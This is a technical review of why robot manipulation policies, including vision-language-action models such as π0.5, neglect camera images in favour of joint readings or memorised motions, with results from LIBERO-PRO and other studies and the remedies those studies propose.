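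Most of the evidence for this comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded actions. The Habitat policies learned by reinforcement learning, so if one with cameras ignored the images, the cause would be different. When images helped the arm avoid a shelf, using them earned more reward.

A policy that learns by imitation never hits a shelf in training, since it only has to predict the next recorded action. The recorded joint positions are often enough for that, because the demonstrator could see the object and moved toward it. If the demonstrator's hand has swung left, the object is probably on the left and the next movement will probably go further left. Once the policy controls the arm, the hand is wherever the policy has sent it, so its position is no longer a good clue to where the object is.

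### How joint readings crowd out images

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues trained policies by imitation, some on images alone and others on images plus the gripper's position, orientation and opening. In their main results, adding the gripper readings lowered average success on eight simulated tasks from 72.6% to 62.8%, a drop of 9.8 percentage points, or 13.5% in relative terms. On real robots, success fell by 20 points. They also report that the readings made performance 15.8% worse, but they don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative drop, and neither matches the simulation results.

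To find out when the extra readings did harm, the team ran a simulated assembly task with the images-only policy, but let the policy that also used the readings choose the actions for ten steps. This made little difference while the arm was continuing a movement, such as moving forward, but success dropped noticeably when the arm had to locate the base or fit the part onto it.

Lu and colleagues trace the problem to the way the network learns. One branch of the network processes images, another processes gripper readings, and together they produce a predicted action $\hat a$. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat a$ and the recorded action $a$. For a single action number, the correction to the image branch's weights $\omega_v$ depends on

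$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_v} = 2\,(\hat a - a)\,\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial \omega_v}$$

The first factor is the error that remains after both branches have contributed. Suppose the recorded movement is 1 cm, the gripper branch already predicts 0.9 cm, and the image branch contributes nothing yet. The remaining error is 0.1 cm, so the image branch gets a tenth of the correction it would get on its own.

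The gripper branch learns faster because its input is just seven numbers that change clearly during the task. When the gripper closes, for example, one of those numbers goes from 1 to 0, while only a few pixels change in the image. But none of the seven numbers gives the object's position, so the robot most needs the neglected image branch when it has to find something.

### Slowing down the faster learner

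To fix this, the team makes smaller updates to the gripper branch at those moments. An algorithm splits each recording where the direction of motion changes, and a small network then estimates the probability $\rho$ that each step belongs to such a transition. The higher $\rho$ is, the less the gripper branch learns from that step. The image branch learns as usual, and the adjustment applies only during the first half of training.

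| Policy | Eight simulated tasks | Six real tasks | Simulated assembly, objects in new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 72.6% | 76 of 120 trials | 78% |
| Images and gripper readings | 62.8% | 52 of 120 | 62% |
| The same, with smaller gripper updates | 80.7% | 99 of 120 | 88% |

The gripper readings were therefore useful once they no longer kept the policy from using the images. To check that the image branch had improved, the team froze it and trained a new output network on its features alone. On assembly with objects in new places, the success rate was 69% with the remedy and 45% without it.

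It's unclear how strong the adjustment was. The printed formula multiplies each update by $\lambda(1-\rho)$, with $\lambda = 0.3$, which would shrink every update by at least 70%. But according to the text, a small $\lambda$ weakens the updates too little, which would fit a factor such as $1 - \lambda\rho$ and a reduction of at most 30%. The timing may not need to be exact. When the team randomly shifted the estimated transitions, success fell by 3 points on two simulated tasks and stayed the same on a real one.

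The problem persisted in policies that started with imitation and then kept learning from newly collected experience. Without the remedy, these policies still did 10 to 21 points worse when they received gripper readings than when they didn't.

### One misleading number

A test on a real arm shows the effect of joint readings more directly. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to put a pen in a holder. They started from π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. All 300 demonstrations used a table 80 cm high. The team then changed the height:

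| Policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With joint state | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| With joint state, height value corrected by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Without joint state, ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without joint state, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, the researchers shifted the reported height to compensate for the new table. The cameras and the table were the same as in the first row, so the images there must already have contained enough information to do the task, but one unfamiliar number, the reported height, had prevented the policy from using it.

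Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the joint state under two conditions. The policy must output movements relative to the hand's current position, so that the same view requires the same movement at any height. The cameras must also show everything the task requires, which is why the wide-angle pair did better on the high table. Across their real-world tests, leaving out the joint state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% with horizontal shifts. Leaving it out would be a poor choice for inserting a peg by feel, because the policy would lose the readings that reveal contact.

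The robot's starting pose can mislead a policy in the same way. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained a simulated humanoid to pick up an apple with whichever hand was nearer. In their first set of demonstrations, the robot started in one pose if the apple was on the left and in another if it was on the right, so the pose indicated which hand to use. Both poses also occurred with the apple in the centre. With a single head-height camera, the resulting policy succeeded in only 5.8% of attempts, averaged over six starting poses.

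The researchers then collected about the same number of demonstrations from eight poses, each with the apple on both sides, and success rose to 63.3%. The robot's behavior still depended partly on its pose. From one pose, a policy with additional wrist cameras used its right hand in 7 of 8 attempts when the apple was on the left. When the researchers changed the starting angles of two right-arm joints to match another pose, it used its right hand in 0 of 4. Starting from that other pose and giving the same two joints the first pose's angles raised right-hand use from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Changing two different joints had no such effect in either pose.

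These are small samples. Changing the joints also changes how the arm looks to the cameras, so the test doesn't separate joint readings from the robot's view of itself. The right wrist camera contributed to the mistake, since masking it reduced wrong-hand attempts from 97.1% to 40.5%.

### Memorised motions

Papers on vision-language-action models often report scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers did so, according to *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, and the standard test uses nearly that layout too.

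*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance and positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% often fell to zero when the objects were moved. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5, the strongest of the three models tested, succeeded in 38% of episodes, while the other two never succeeded.

In one example, the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing, but a can of alphabet soup stood in its place, and the arm picked up the soup. When nothing stood there, the gripper closed on air. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the motion. These examples come without failure counts, but they are consistent with the zeros in the main results.

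LIBERO-PRO's overall average hides much of this. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that the memorised motion is still correct when an object's colour changes or the instruction is reworded. OpenVLA, one of the models that scored zero when objects were moved, still averages 52% over all the changes.

Some of the failures on new tasks may also come from the testing software. The benchmark stores the new instruction inside a file, but the usual programs read the instruction from the file's unchanged name, so the robot gets the old instruction and is scored on the new task. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent rerun in which π0.5's score on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% when it received the right instruction. The tests with moved objects don't have this problem, because their instructions stay the same.

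### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

A model that reaches for an object's old position might be unable to find the object, or it might find it and go to the old position anyway. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in six models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped two objects and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models closed it almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

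The team then asked for a different object in a familiar scene. Three models still went where that scene's original task would have sent them. They were using their cameras to recognise the scene, not to locate the requested object. π0 and two related models, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, as if the instruction specified a location.

In π0.5, though, the network did contain information about the object's new location. These networks use attention weights, which control how much one part of the input contributes to the processing of another. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the attention from its name to its new position in the image rose from 0% to 30%. The arm still usually went to where an object had been before it was moved.

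The instruction can affect π0.5's actions by two routes. It can change how the network processes the image, which then guides the action, or it can influence the action directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. They used a stricter count that excluded positions where the gripper might have closed by habit, which lowered the starting figure to 29 of 200:

| Route blocked | Gripper closed on the moved object |
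|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Directly to the action | 64 of 200 |

So π0.5 was already using its images to find objects, but the direct route often pulled the arm back to the old position. With the direct route blocked, the gripper still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 episodes.

This led to a remedy without retraining. π0.5 generates a movement by starting with random numbers and refining them in small steps. Let $v$ be the change it would normally make at one step, $v_g$ the part of $v$ that disappears when the image route is blocked, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The modified step is

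$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

This strengthens the image route and removes the direct one. Success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on the LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects that the team used for this diagnosis and five similar tasks. On ordinary LIBERO, it fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The remedy didn't help with barbecue sauce, because the name drew little extra attention to the right bottle, and strengthening the image route can't help if the network hasn't found the object.

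### Newer models resist these changes better

Singh and Kanjilal's model, RageVLA, has a part that turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions. They trained it on 132,610 simulated demonstrations, nearly all with the objects and furniture in new places. It averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 on the public leaderboard. In a separate test with the target moved 28 cm in one direction, RageVLA succeeded 86.5% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 10.5% of the time. RageVLA's success rate was only 49.5% when the target moved the same distance at a right angle to the first direction.

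RageVLA learned only LIBERO's own objects and tasks. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model, which averaged 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO, excluding tests that change the surroundings, compared with 58.6% for π0.5. But this average includes two kinds of change under which a memorised motion can still succeed. If CogACT2 scored 95% on both kinds, it would have averaged only about 31% on moved objects and changed tasks.

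A model that handles one kind of change well may handle another poorly. On LIBERO-Plus, a related benchmark, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2% of episodes when the robot's starting state changed, but in only 58.4% when the object layout changed.

Other projects change how the model learns or how its parts connect. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models neglect instructions because each recording pairs many images with a single sentence. They first use images alone to train the part that produces movements, then add the instructions. Their best version averaged 27% on moved objects and changed tasks, again compared with 11% for π0.5.

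In *FocusVLA*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier design let the network rely on a compact summary and bypass detail in the images. They made the network look up image details in a separate step, which helped raise average success on LIBERO from 95.6% to 97.0% for a single policy covering all four groups of tasks. The test used familiar layouts, so it doesn't show whether the new design copes better with moved objects.

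### What each test can prove

Several kinds of test can help determine whether a policy uses its cameras, but they answer different questions:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the sensor | Whether some policy can do the task without it | Whether the original policy uses it |
| Mask the sensor during a test | Whether this policy needs it in these conditions | Whether a failure comes from missing information or from an unfamiliar blank input |
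| Move the object | Whether the policy adapts | Why it fails, if it does |
| Swap internal states between episodes | Whether those states affect the action | Which information in them matters |
| Decode internal states | Whether they contain the information | Whether the policy acts on it |
| Draw a saliency map | Which parts of the image the network weights most | Whether those parts determine the action |

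Masking an input can fail to reveal that a policy uses it, so replacing the input with false information is often a better test. When Singh and Kanjilal removed RageVLA's list of object positions in familiar layouts, success stayed at 96.5%. When they kept the list but gave each object another object's position, without changing the images, success fell to 21.5%. The arm followed the list when it was present, even though the policy could manage without it by using other inputs.

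Moving an object is the most practical test, but a robot could fail it because the new position is unlike anything in training. The standard test on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, always puts the blocks in the same positions. To avoid the problem of unfamiliar positions, Jiang and colleagues chose new ones from the range used in training. One model's average still fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five, so unfamiliar positions can't be the whole explanation.

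Decoding and swapping work best together, as in the peg-insertion experiments. Saliency maps are weaker evidence. The maps in *FocusVLA* changed from scattered to concentrated on the objects and points of contact, which is encouraging. But in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, blocking the direct route more than doubled successful reaches while the attention from the action to the moved object hardly changed, so a map of that attention would not have shown the improvement.

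A good blind baseline doesn't prove that a sighted policy ignores its camera, since the sighted policy may solve the same episodes by looking. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about language. They trained a small network that received images and a task number but couldn't read instructions, and it scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't prove that a model understands instructions, though it may.

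In familiar scenes, π0.5 could have reached the objects using memorised positions alone. It still reached nearly all of them when its direct route was blocked, so it had a working visual route even though the task didn't require one.

A low blind score can be just as misleading. A model that uses its camera only to recognise the scene would fail without images, even though it doesn't use them to locate the object.

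Researchers could test whether the sighted Pick policy uses its cameras in the episodes that a blind arm can also solve. They would add a box to the camera images where there is only empty space, and leave the real scene, the target coordinates and the joint readings unchanged. If the arm goes around the imaginary box, it is using its cameras to avoid clutter, but if it goes straight through, it may be acting blind.
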